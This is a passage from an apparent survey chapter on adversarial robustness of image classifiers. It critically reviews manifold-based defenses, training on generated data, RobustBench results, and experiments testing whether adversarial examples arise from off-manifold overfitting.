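The Robust Manifold Defense trains the classifier C to treat alike the pairs of nearly identical images that the overpowered attack finds. It chooses the classifier's parameters to minimize:

μ · max L(C(G(z)), C(G(z′))) + (1 − μ) · average of L(y, C(x))

The maximum is over all pairs of codes with ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2η + 2ε, and the average is over the labeled training images. L is large when its two arguments disagree, and μ balances the two goals. As before, ε is the perturbation budget, and η is how closely the generator can reproduce a real image.

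This limit follows from the triangle inequality, as did 2η + ε for the attack. The extra ε is there because the defense assumes only that the real image x is within η of the generator's outputs, so the attacker's image x′ may be up to η + ε away.

Ilyas and colleagues infer that protecting all such pairs also protects real images, but this doesn't follow. The inequality limits the distance between the two generated images, while the attacked image x′ may lie off the manifold, where the classifier can give a different label than it gives G(z′). The inference would hold if a projection came first, but the retrained MNIST classifier receives its images directly. In practice, the method also uses PGD training, which does cover off-manifold changes:

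1. Train a classifier with PGD, using an ℓ2 budget of 1.5.
2. Run the overpowered attack to find 50 pairs of codes.
3. Take one small gradient step that makes the classifier's outputs on each pair more alike.
4. Continue PGD training for five epochs (passes through the training images).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about ten times.

The schedule had to be chosen carefully because too many generated pairs could make the classifier overfit to artifacts of the generator and guess at random on real digits.

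The table gives robust accuracy on MNIST test images under a 40-step PGD attack. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the classifier's outputs on clean and attacked images.

| ℓ2 budget | PGD training | TRADES | Robust Manifold Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89.93% | 91.88% | 96.26% |
| 2.5 | 76.09% | 69.59% | 95.21% |

All three classifiers were trained with a budget of 1.5. When the attacker's budget rose to 2.5, PGD training lost 14 points and TRADES lost 22, but the Robust Manifold Defense lost only one. This is surprising because a change of about 1.45 is enough on average to fool an undefended MNIST classifier.

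The classifier may really have learned to resist larger changes than PGD training alone would have exposed it to, because with ε = 1.5 the formula allows pairs at least 3.0 apart. But the whole schedule contains only about ten gradient steps on such pairs. The other possibility is that retraining made the gradients less useful, so PGD missed adversarial examples that exist.

Ilyas and colleagues reported results only for PGD. Running it for 100 steps instead of 40 lowered accuracy by at most 0.05 points, but extra steps help little if the gradients are misleading. A quick further test would be to reuse images that fool the ordinary PGD-trained network, and a more thorough one would use attacks that need no gradients. Another would be to keep increasing the allowed perturbation and check that accuracy eventually falls to zero. Without such tests, the 95.21% is a loose upper bound on accuracy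 under attack.

### Errors missing from the training set

Ilyas and colleagues developed this schedule after noticing a form of overfitting. With enough PGD training, their classifier resisted every attack on its training images, so further PGD training helped little, and robust accuracy on test images stalled at about 90% after 10 to 20 epochs. The overpowered attack still found errors because it could search among digits that the generator produced.

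They suggested that training on these errors moved the classifier away from a solution it was stuck in, and that further PGD training then led to a better one. If so, the content of the generated pairs may have mattered less than the fact that training on them moved the classifier. Comparing this training with random parameter changes of the same size would help separate the two effects.

They also retrained a classifier that labeled CelebA faces as male or female. Before retraining, 57% of the pairs that met the distance limit got different labels, and 22% did afterwards. The average divergence between the classifier's two outputs for each pair fell from 2.47 to 0.08. The attack can always find some pairs with different labels, because a continuous generator produces a connected set of faces. If the classifier calls some of these male and others female, there are nearly identical faces on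 either side of its boundary. Retraining can only make the classifier less confident near that boundary, and the fall in divergence indicates that it did.

### Training on and off the manifold at once

In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) tested whether a classifier that is robust to changes along the manifold is also robust to changes that leave it. Since nobody knows the true manifold of photographs, they built a data set with a known one. They trained StyleGAN, a GAN that produces detailed images, on photographs from ten broad ImageNet classes, and replaced each of 76,680 photographs with the closest image they could find among StyleGAN's outputs. Every image in the new data set therefore lies exactly on the learned manifold and comes with its latent code w.

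Their method, Dual Manifold Adversarial Training (DMAT), adds together the worst-case losses from two attacks:

minimize over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255 of L(θ, G(w) + δ, y) + maximum over ‖λ‖∞ ≤ 0.02 of L(θ, G(w + λ), y) ]

The first attack changes pixels, as in ordinary adversarial training, while the second changes the latent code, so the resulting image stays on the manifold. Training on the second attack alone is on-manifold adversarial training, which David Stutz and colleagues studied earlier. After training, the classifier takes images directly, without projecting them first.

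| Training | Clean accuracy | Under PGD on pixels | Under PGD on the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Adversarial, pixels only | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| Adversarial, code only | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| DMAT | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

Training on changes to the code alone raised clean accuracy by more than three points but gave almost no protection against changes to pixels. Training on changes to pixels alone likewise gave little protection against changes to the code. This confirms the gap in the argument for the Robust Manifold Defense, because a classifier can become more robust on the manifold and still be vulnerable just off it.

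DMAT combined most of the benefits of the two, but was slightly less robust to pixel changes than ordinary adversarial training. It did better against several attacks it had not trained on. Accuracy rose from 19.8% to 31.8% under an attack that adds artificial fog, and from 42.0% to 51.4% under an ℓ2 attack. On the original photographs, which need not lie on the learned manifold, DMAT's clean accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 71.1% for training on pixels alone, but its accuracy under PGD was 2.7 points lower.

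These figures come from the September 2020 preprint, and Lin and colleagues used a larger latent space for the conference version. The generative model mainly improved accuracy on clean inputs and resistance to unfamiliar attacks, while resistance to small pixel changes still came from ordinary adversarial training.

### Building an autoencoder into training

*Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection* (Li, Yin and colleagues, AAAI 2025) uses a filter like MagNet's but trains the classifier to work with it. The method first trains an autoencoder M to reproduce clean images, then freezes it. During adversarial training, PGD attacks the autoencoder and classifier F together, searching for the change δ that maximizes the loss L(F(M(x + δ)), y). The classifier then learns to label M(x + δ) correctly. The paper also uses the autoencoder in adversarial distillation, in which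 a small network learns from a larger robust one.

On CIFAR-10, adding the autoencoder to PGD training lowered clean accuracy from 83.75% to 82.34%. It raised accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning, from 48.45% to 82.20%. That would be far higher than the best models trained on tens of millions of extra images achieve.

The paper's 82.20% can't be read as robust accuracy, because its main tests don't measure white-box robustness. Li and colleagues write that the autoencoder "must remain undetected by the adversary", since an attacker who knew of it could attack both networks together. It is also a warning sign that FGSM, which takes a single step, did more damage than AutoAttack, reducing accuracy to 79.21%.

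Attacks made on a separate network are more informative. PGD examples computed on a different adversarially trained network reduced the new method's accuracy to 61.13%, although the attacker had no access to the autoencoder or the classifier. Without the autoencoder, accuracy was 61.27%. Across all the transferred attacks on PGD-trained networks, adding the autoencoder changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +5.2 points.

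The autoencoder is also too simple to have learned much about photographs. For CIFAR-10, it has three layers, each with three 3 × 3 filters, or about 250 parameters in total. It never reduces the image to a smaller representation, so nothing forces it to discard off-manifold directions. To keep the autoencoder secret, Li and colleagues propose training many autoencoders as decoys and holding others in reserve. MagNet's designers proposed a similar approach before Carlini and Wagner attacked 32 autoencoders at once. The classifier would probably still partly resist an attack through both networks because it was trained against exactly that attack, but this protection would come from adversarial training.

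### Robust overfitting and the need for more data

The gap that Ilyas and colleagues saw on MNIST is larger on harder data sets, where robust accuracy on test images falls as training continues, rather than just stalling. Rice and colleagues found this drop on every data set they tried. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the error under attack rose from 71.9% at its lowest to 78.6% at the end of training. On SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, it rose from 39.0% to 45.6%.

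Early stopping eliminated the apparent advantage of TRADES over plain PGD training. TRADES had reported a CIFAR-10 error under attack of 43.4%, and plain PGD training with early stopping reached 42.3% with the same network design and attack. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%.

They then tested the usual remedies for overfitting on a smaller CIFAR-10 network. Cutout hides a random patch of each training image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. The last row shows the results of adding 500,000 previously unlabeled photographs that an ordinary classifier labeled.

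| Remedy | Error under attack, end of training | Lowest error during training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.9% | 46.7% |
| ℓ1 penalty on weights | 53.0% | 48.6% |
| Weight decay | 55.2% | 46.4% |
| Cutout | 48.8% | 46.7% |
| Mixup | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| Extra photographs | 47.1% | 40.2% |

Only the extra photographs clearly beat early stopping. The error still varied a lot from one epoch to the next, so the best result required both extra data and stopping at a good moment. Weight decay, which works well on idle weights in the linear example, couldn't prevent robust overfitting without also holding back learning. Wider networks still overfitted but had lower error under attack, which is evidence against Galloway and colleagues' advice to use smaller ones.

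### Generated images as extra training data

Real photographs that suit a given task may be scarce, so in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues asked whether a generative model trained only on the original training set could supply the extra images. They sampled many images from the model, labeled them, and used them in adversarial training. The resulting classifier doesn't need the generator to label new images, so an attacker has no filter to get around.

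Generated images help adversarial training even though a generator trained on the same images as the classifier adds no new information. Adversarial training only checks the classifier in small regions around its training points. Generated images add points between the original ones, so training checks the classifier in more places. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell suggest a geometric reason why the number of points needed could be enormous.

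Better generators have improved robustness further. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) replaced an early diffusion model with a newer one that makes more realistic images in about 20 steps. Without outside photographs, their classifiers reached 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100, 4.58 and 8.03 points above the previous best. By then, every top-ranked model trained on those two data sets without outside photographs used diffusion-generated images.

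The public RobustBench ranking has results for a single network design, WideResNet-70-16, across these changes. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Training images | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| With extra real photographs | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| With 100 million generated images | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
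| With images from a newer diffusion model | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Training recipes also changed over these years, so the data may not explain all of the improvement. Still, generated images helped at least as much as real ones, and those from the newer generator also improved clean accuracy.

In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) add a diffusion model's internal representations of images as a training signal. They found that this consistently improved robustness and complemented training on generated images. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) uses a text diffusion model to supply varied prompts for adversarial training of language models.

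### The current RobustBench ranking

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if one is known. As of May 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model in its collection of downloadable models is a very large network from a 2024 study of how robustness grows with scale. It has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. The second-ranked model, MeanSparse, has 93.60% clean accuracy and 73.10% robust accuracy.

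Bunzel's higher figure of 75.28% appears to be an older result for MeanSparse, since the clean accuracy is the same. On CIFAR-100, an attack with BPDA reduced a related MeanSparse model's robust accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%, and RobustBench now ranks Wang and colleagues' network first, at 42.66%. That network was trained on 50 million generated images, a thousand times the number in the original training set. Several leading CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench used 20 million or more.

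The ranking doesn't compare these models with projection defenses such as Defense-GAN, because Croce and colleagues exclude defenses that use randomness, block gradients or run an optimization loop on each input. Such defenses often only make attacks harder to carry out.

Scores may also be somewhat inflated. Pan, Tang and colleagues ask in *Rethinking RobustBench* whether huge sets of generated images contain many that closely resemble the benchmark's test images. If so, some of the measured gain would come from this resemblance and might not carry over to new photographs.

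### How much of the gap is left?

Certified training aims to produce networks that can be proved to resist every change within the budget. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) found that adding one, five or ten million generated images to this training mostly eliminated the gap between training and test robustness on CIFAR-10. Networks with the largest gaps gained the most. With the gap mostly closed, removing dropout, a standard protection against overfitting, improved the results further.

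But closing the gap between training and test accuracy doesn't make a network very robust. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the best certified accuracy in that study was 41.78%, only a few points higher than without generated images. When training and test accuracy are both low, overfitting is no longer the main problem, so adding more images of the same kind can do little to help.

The training method also affects the gap between training and test robustness. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) compared two methods on CIFAR-100 with the same 50,000 generated images. The gap was 14.32 points for one method and 2.51 for the paper's own. Even so, Shi and colleagues concluded from their theoretical analysis that some gap is inevitable.

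*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes research on CIFAR-10 in which robust accuracy rose with network and dataset size but leveled off near 90%. One reason is that some of the attacked images also fool people, so they are no longer valid adversarial examples. Adding more generated images also helps less when their quality is poor.

### Classifying by generating each class

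A generative model can also replace the classifier. Alirezaei and Tasdizen (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion*, train a conditional GAN, whose generator G(z, c) takes a class c as well as a latent code. To label an image x, they search within each class for the code that minimizes:

‖G(z, c) − x‖ − β log P(z)

They then choose the class with the lowest result. The first part of the result measures how well that class can reproduce the image. The second penalizes codes that would be unusual in training, so that the generator doesn't use them to imitate images from other classes. Without this penalty, clean accuracy on MNIST fell from 97.50% to 86.71%.

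A small change in the image can change this classifier's scores only slightly, which isn't true of an ordinary classifier. If the attacker moves x by a distance ε, the distance from x to each generated image changes by at most ε, and so does the best score for each class. Suppose the right class scores 3 and the next best scores 7. The attacker then needs a change with an ℓ2 norm of at least 2 to make the two scores equal. This guarantee holds only if the search finds the best code for each class, which gradient descent may not do.

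The attacker also gets usable gradients. The score depends directly on x, and at the best code a small change in z has no first-order effect on the score. The attacker can therefore compute the gradient without differentiating through the search, and use it to move x away from the best image of the right class and toward the best image of a wrong class. In Defense-GAN, the attacker's gradient has to pass through the search.

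The table compares robust accuracy under attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The black-box column gives the lower of two results with different substitute classifiers.

| Data and method | Clean accuracy | Black-box FGSM | White-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, inversion | 97.50% | 95.63% | 85.77% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | – | 96.54% | 92.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST, inversion | 84.48% | 72.13% | 36.92% |
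| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training | – | 69.45% | 71.70% |

The white-box attack on inversion is much more effective than the black-box one, as expected when gradients are useful. This makes these figures more believable than Defense-GAN's original ones, although they come from the method's designers. Under white-box attack, inversion is clearly less robust than adversarial training, especially on Fashion-MNIST. The guarantee doesn't prevent this, because changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 8.4, which can exceed the distance between images of different classes.

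Alirezaei and Tasdizen also report that inversion beats Defense-GAN under BPDA, which left Defense-GAN with 55% accuracy on MNIST. Athalye and colleagues reported the same figure for an attack with an ℓ2 limit, so it isn't directly comparable with results for an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3.

Inversion takes a lot of computation because it repeats the search for every class. With 200 steps for each of ten restarts, a ten-class problem takes 20,000 steps per image, ten times as many as Defense-GAN with the same settings. ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take two million. Accuracy also depends on how well the generator covers each class. On Fashion-MNIST, inversion's clean accuracy is about nine points below that of the ordinary classifier in Defense-GAN's tests. The experiments covered only small grayscale images, and a generator for color photographs would have to reproduce far more variation.

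## Is adversarial vulnerability a form of overfitting?

Training on generated images makes classifiers more robust, but this doesn't explain why classifiers are vulnerable. If the overfitting argument for projection is right, attacks on an ordinary classifier should move images off the data manifold, where the training data don't determine the classifier's behavior. Errors on the manifold should also behave like ordinary test errors and become rarer as the training set grows. Nobody knows the true manifold of photographs, so the clearest tests of these predictions use artificial images whose manifold the researchers built.

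### Letters with a known manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) ran the central experiment in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. They built a data set called FONTS from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. A program shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter by random amounts, then draws it as a 28 × 28 image. Six numbers describe the transformation, and together with the letter and the typeface they determine every pixel. The data manifold is the set of all images the program can draw. The program is differentiable, so gradient descent can search for the settings that produce the image closest to any given one.

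They trained small convolutional networks on between 250 and 40,000 of these images, with five networks for each size of training set, and attacked each network in two ways. The ordinary attack was PGD on the pixels, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The on-manifold attack changed the latent code z, here the six transformation numbers, and let the program redraw the letter:

maximize L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y) over all ζ with ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ 0.3

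Here f is the classifier and dec is the drawing program. Every image this attack produces lies on the manifold.

Moving along a manifold can change what an image shows. If an attack turns a handwritten 5 into a 6, a classifier that returns 6 is correct. Stutz and colleagues therefore count an on-manifold image as adversarial only if its original label is still the most probable one under the true data distribution. On FONTS, they ensured this by keeping the letter fixed during the attack. They repeated the experiments on EMNIST (a larger relative of MNIST), Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, where they had to approximate each class's manifold with a generative model combining a VAE and a GAN.

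### Ordinary attacks leave the manifold

Stutz and colleagues projected 4,377 ordinary adversarial examples from FONTS back onto the manifold. The closest point was almost always the original image, and its distance from the adversarial example was about the size of the perturbation. The perturbations therefore pointed away from the manifold almost at right angles. They found the same pattern on EMNIST, where they approximated the manifold near each image by a flat surface through its 50 nearest neighbors.

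They explain that if training succeeds, the loss is close to zero everywhere on the manifold near a typical image, so moving along the manifold hardly changes the loss. The gradient points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so it has to point away from the manifold.

The right angle is weaker evidence than it appears, because almost any change to the pixels would be nearly at a right angle to the manifold. With the letter and typeface fixed, the manifold has six dimensions in a 784-dimensional pixel space, so a random direction keeps only √(6/784), or about 9%, of its length along it. The angle confirms that attacks move off the manifold, but it doesn't show that they do so more than random changes would.

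The successful projections support the claim that projection can undo ordinary attacks, but the search held the letter and typeface at their true values. A real defense would not know these values, and fixing them meant the search could never return the wrong letter. The attacks also did not account for the projection, so the results apply only to attackers who are unaware of it, a setting in which MagNet had already done well.

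### More training data cures only the on-manifold errors

As the training set grew, test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often. The two rates were closely related on FONTS and EMNIST. Stutz and colleagues attribute the looser relationship on Fashion-MNIST to a generative model that did not match real clothing closely enough. But the success rate of ordinary attacks barely depended on test error unless the network had been adversarially trained.

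A success rate at one fixed budget could hide a gradual improvement. But on CelebA, the average perturbation size led to the same conclusion, as did tests with the Carlini-Wagner attack, attacks transferred from other networks, and other network designs.

These results support different parts of the case for projection. The link between test error and on-manifold attacks supports the assumption that a classifier's errors on the manifold are ordinary ones that more data will reduce. The lack of such a link for ordinary attacks supports the claim that the training data do not determine the classifier's behavior off the manifold, since more letters from the manifold add no information about the space around it. It also means that the weakness is not ordinary overfitting, because adding data, the standard cure for overfitting, lowered test error without making the networks harder to fool with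 ordinary attacks.

Stutz and colleagues also used the experiment to dispute the idea that accuracy and robustness necessarily conflict. They object that a well-known theoretical example of such a conflict lets the attacker change an image's true label, and that a comparison of ImageNet classifiers mixed networks of different designs. When they kept the design fixed and added training data, accuracy improved and robustness did not get worse.

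Adversarial training on FONTS needed about 1.5 to 2 times as many images as ordinary training to reach the same clean accuracy. This increase is small compared with Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's worst-case bounds, but matching clean accuracy is much easier than being correct throughout the space around the manifold.

### Adversarial training on the manifold

If on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary errors, training on them should improve accuracy on clean images. Stutz and colleagues tested this by replacing the pixel attack in adversarial training with their attack on the latent code. This attack finds difficult versions of each image, even ones that would be rare in a random sample.

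On FONTS, test error fell substantially, especially with few training images, and a learned approximation of the manifold worked almost as well as the true one. The benefit was still significant on EMNIST but shrank on Fashion-MNIST, where the generative model matched the data less closely. Stutz and colleagues recovered the benefit on Fashion-MNIST without a generative model by searching for the most damaging shift, shear, scaling and rotation of each image, which also worked better than random transformations. Simple knowledge of which changes preserve a label was therefore more useful there than an inaccurate learned manifold.

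On-manifold training cannot replace ordinary adversarial training. When Stutz and colleagues combined the two, clean accuracy rose but robustness to pixel changes fell. Lin and colleagues later found a similar result with their own combination.

### Training on 66 million drawings

Perhaps 40,000 images are too few, and a classifier with enough data would learn the right rule everywhere. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, came close to testing this with unlimited data. Their program draws a curve as a 60 × 60 image, and the classifier has to decide whether the curve crosses itself. The program can compute the correct answer for any curve, so it can label as many images as the researchers want. In SineNet, the version they studied most, each curve is a sum of 300 random sine waves. The image depends on 100 points along the curve, each with two coordinates,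 so the manifold has at most 200 dimensions in a pixel space of 3,600.

They trained a standard image network, ResNet-34, on 66 million of these drawings without ever showing it the same one twice, so it had no chance to memorize images it would see again. The task does need a lot of data. The same network reached 89.35% accuracy with about 33,000 drawings and 97.95% with two million.

The table shows its accuracy after training on all 66 million examples. For the attack on the latent code, the table uses the most damaging of the nine attack sizes the researchers tried, and accuracy is measured against the correct label of the redrawn curve. The pixel attack has an ℓ2 budget of 0.15. The researchers found changes below that size very hard to see.

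| Training | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 98.75% |
| Ordinary | On the latent code | 94.8% |
| Ordinary | On the pixels | 12.86% |
| With random noise added to the pixels | On the pixels | 92.84% |

Restricting the attack to the manifold reduced the error rate from 87% to about 5%. Training on noisy images, which Kindermans and Staats describe as inflating the manifold to include nearby off-manifold images, reduced it to about 7%. Either step removed more than 90% of the errors.

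Most of the remaining errors were on difficult drawings. Kindermans and Staats estimated how far each latent code was from one with a different correct answer. About 6% of all drawings were extremely close to the boundary between the two answers, compared with 53% of those that the network misclassified without an attack. The successful on-manifold attacks also tended to involve curves near this boundary, where people also find the answer hard to see. The pixel attack on the ordinarily trained network succeeded on both easy and difficult drawings.

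This is the best evidence that most adversarial examples can be an off-manifold problem, and it rules out ordinary overfitting as the cause on this task. The two interventions also complement each other, because noise training could have helped by making the network smoother in every direction, including along the manifold. The attack on the latent code did not change the network and still had little effect.

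Goodfellow and colleagues had found noise training almost useless, which seems to conflict with the SineNet result. They trained MNIST networks with random pixel noise of up to 0.25, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 still fooled the networks 86% to 90% of the time, about as often as without the noise. The results probably differ because of the size of the noise. The SineNet noise had a typical ℓ2 norm of 4.8, 32 times the attacker's budget, while the MNIST noise was no larger than the attack. Random noise has only a small component in any one damaging direction, so it has to be much larger than the attack to move inputs as far in that direction.

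That requirement becomes harder to meet as images grow. Kindermans and Staats repeated the experiment with 120 × 120 drawings. Clean accuracy rose to 99.59%, but the network became more vulnerable to pixel attacks. The overfitting argument predicts this when unused dimensions are added, although the larger drawings also show some extra detail. Noise training restored accuracy to 96.50% under an attack of 0.15. Doubling the budget to 0.30, to allow the same change per pixel as before, lowered it to 88.52%. They note that noise training had worked much less well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in earlier research, and they don't expect it to scale indefinitely.

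Kindermans and Staats conclude that the idea behind defenses such as Defense-GAN was sound, and that these defenses failed because it is difficult to learn a good enough manifold. Their experiment supports the first claim better than the second, because they always used the true manifold and never tried to learn one.

### Spheres with errors on the manifold

Errors on the manifold can be common and hard to excuse. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers to distinguish points on two spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3. A point's distance from the center determines its class, so an attack that moves a point around its sphere never changes the correct answer.

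After training on 50 million points, a neural network made no errors on 20 million new ones. PGD confined to the sphere still found errors near typical points. On the inner sphere, these errors were an average of 0.18 away, much closer than the nearest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere, which were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that in many dimensions, even a very rare error must be close to most points. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error can be at most about:

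Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

Here n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With n = 500 and a 1% error rate, the limit is 2.33 / 22.4 = 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in a million raises the limit only to 0.21. The formula makes no assumptions about the classifier, and three very different networks came close to the limit. On this data set, a classifier can become much more robust only by making far fewer errors.

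A network can make no errors on a large test set and still have adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues showed this with a simpler network whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients. The network is perfect if all of them lie within a certain range. When it was trained on a million points, it made no errors in a large random test, yet most of its coefficients were outside the range. The deviations canceled out on typical points, but an attacker could find points where they did not. When it was trained on the full 50 million points, all 500 coefficients were within the range and the adversarial examples disappeared. This resembles overfitting in that more data fixed the problem, but ordinary test error would never have revealed it.

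The spheres disprove the idea that adversarial examples must leave the manifold. They are less relevant to photographs, because each sphere has 499 dimensions and only one direction leads off it. The attack found no errors when the space had fewer than 100 dimensions, and Pope and colleagues estimate that common image sets all have intrinsic dimensions below 50. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that the limit explains the weakness of real classifiers. For MNIST, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images and lay at an average distance of 6.59. A real convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so a network with its test error could have been far more robust.

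### The Dimpled Manifold Model

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes an explanation for how training produces off-manifold weaknesses. If images are points on a flat sheet in the middle of a room, with cats and dogs scattered over it, a person might separate the two classes with vertical walls. Shamir and colleagues argue that a network instead moves its decision boundary close to the whole sheet, then bends it slightly so that it passes just below the cats and just above the dogs. The network then classifies the space above the sheet as cat and the space below it as dog, although neither contains recognizable animals.

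They call the two phases clinging and dimpling. Shallow dimples are easier to learn than deep ones, and they are enough if the network's scores change steeply in the vertical direction. But then a tiny vertical step takes any image across the boundary. They think adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples, which lowers clean accuracy because the boundary has to turn more sharply.

The researchers observed both phases in two and three dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 network, they could measure only the average distance from test images to the decision boundary, which fell quickly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated. This fits the model but doesn't prove that the boundary follows the manifold, since boundaries of many other shapes would also pass close to the images.

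To test the model on real images, they trained autoencoders and made small changes to each image's latent code to find the directions along the learned manifold near that image. They then compared unrestricted PGD with PGD restricted to those directions or to the perpendicular ones. The table gives the ℓ2 size of the change each restricted attack needed, relative to the unrestricted attack. The last row gives the ratio expected for on-manifold attacks on a linear classifier that is equally sensitive in every direction. This ratio is √(n/k), where n is the number of pixel values and k is the length of the latent code.

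| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values, n | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Length of latent code, k | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Off-manifold attack | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| On-manifold attack | 3.64 | 6.23 | 5.70 |
| Expected for on-manifold attack | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

Attacks restricted to off-manifold directions needed changes barely larger than unrestricted attacks did, while attacks restricted to the manifold needed changes about four to six times as large. This supports the claim that eliminating off-manifold directions removes most of an attacker's advantage. But the values in the last two rows are similar, so the networks are not necessarily unusually sensitive off the manifold. There may just be many more directions there. Shamir and colleagues' comparison with random vectors also supports this explanation, because the attacks on MNIST and ImageNet were less perpendicular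 to the manifold than random changes would be.

The absolute sizes of on-manifold perturbations are discouraging for projection on large images. On ImageNet, the on-manifold attack needed an ℓ2 change of only 0.849. Spread evenly over 150,528 values, that is about 0.002 per value, or half of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. Shamir and colleagues say such a change is too small to see. An attacker confined to this learned manifold could therefore still fool the classifier without visibly changing the image.

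The measurements depend on autoencoders that were not very accurate. The average ℓ2 distance between an image and its reconstruction was 7.9 on CIFAR-10 and 38.8 on ImageNet, far larger than even the on-manifold attacks. On MNIST it was 2.1, about twice the size of an unrestricted attack. The directions along the learned manifold were taken at the reconstruction, so they may differ from the true directions at the original image. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet autoencoders were also trained on only two classes.

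### Linearity and transfer between models

The main alternative to overfitting is Goodfellow and colleagues' linearity account, in which many small pixel changes add up to a large change in the output. Their simplest example is a linear classifier that distinguishes the digits 3 and 7. FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised its test error from 1.6% to 99%. A linear classifier has little capacity to fit accidental details, so the excess capacity of large networks cannot be the whole explanation. But linear classifiers can also have idle weights, so the example doesn't rule them out as a cause. The two accounts can both be true, because linearity explains how small changes add up, while the overfitting argument concerns why the classifier has weights in those directions at all. Linearity alone also doesn't easily explain why PGD, which can follow a curved loss surface, is so much stronger than the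 single-step FGSM.

Transfer between models better distinguishes between the two accounts, because networks that had overfitted at random should not make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues tested adversarial images made for a neural network on a linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a network that is much less linear because its units respond only near particular points. Goodfellow and colleagues inferred that different networks learn similar weights because they learn real regularities in the data.

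They also averaged the outputs of twelve networks that differed only in their random choices during training. The averaged classifier's error rate was 91.1% when the attack targeted all twelve networks and 87.9% when it targeted only one. If each network's weaknesses were its own, averaging in the other eleven should have corrected the errors from the single-network attack.

Galloway and colleagues reply that overfitting need not be random, which could explain why networks trained on the same images share mistakes. But attacks also transfer between networks trained on separate images. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, split the MNIST training set in half, trained a network on each half, and found that attacks computed on one network fooled the other 98% of the time. These shared errors can't come from memorizing particular images, so they must reflect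 the data distribution or the training method.

The size of the changes suggests that networks have individual weaknesses too. The transferred attacks had an average ℓ2 norm of 5.1, whereas 2.05 was enough to fool a standard MNIST network directly. Part of the difference is because an attacker who can't see the target network has to make larger changes to be confident of fooling it. The rest could come from weaknesses that each network acquires by chance during training, which an attacker could exploit by knowing its parameters but not by having only a similar network.

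A 2019 experiment by a group at MIT, described in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, challenges the overfitting argument more directly. Shamir and colleagues explain it with two classes, cats and guacamole. The researchers alter every cat image until a trained network classifies it as guacamole, and every guacamole image until the network classifies it as a cat. They then train a new network only on the altered images, using the first network's labels. To a person, every label looks wrong, yet the new network correctly classifies a large share of unaltered test images.

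The second network could not have learned anything useful from the first network's weaknesses if they were pure accidents. The MIT group concluded that the alterations contain faint but real patterns that help predict the class and that people don't notice. This conclusion fits the model of Haldar and colleagues, in which classifiers use small off-manifold shifts as clues, better than it fits the idle-weights explanation. Shamir and colleagues instead suggest that the altered images form a second, shifted manifold, and that dimpling around it recreates almost the same boundary. They illustrate this explanation with a diagram but offer no measurement, and they list transfer between different kinds of classifier as the main open problem for their model.

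### Removing dimensions directly

If surplus dimensions cause adversarial vulnerability, removing them should reduce it. Carlini and Wagner tested this on MNIST using principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the data vary along them. Keeping only the first K components projects each image onto a flat K-dimensional surface.

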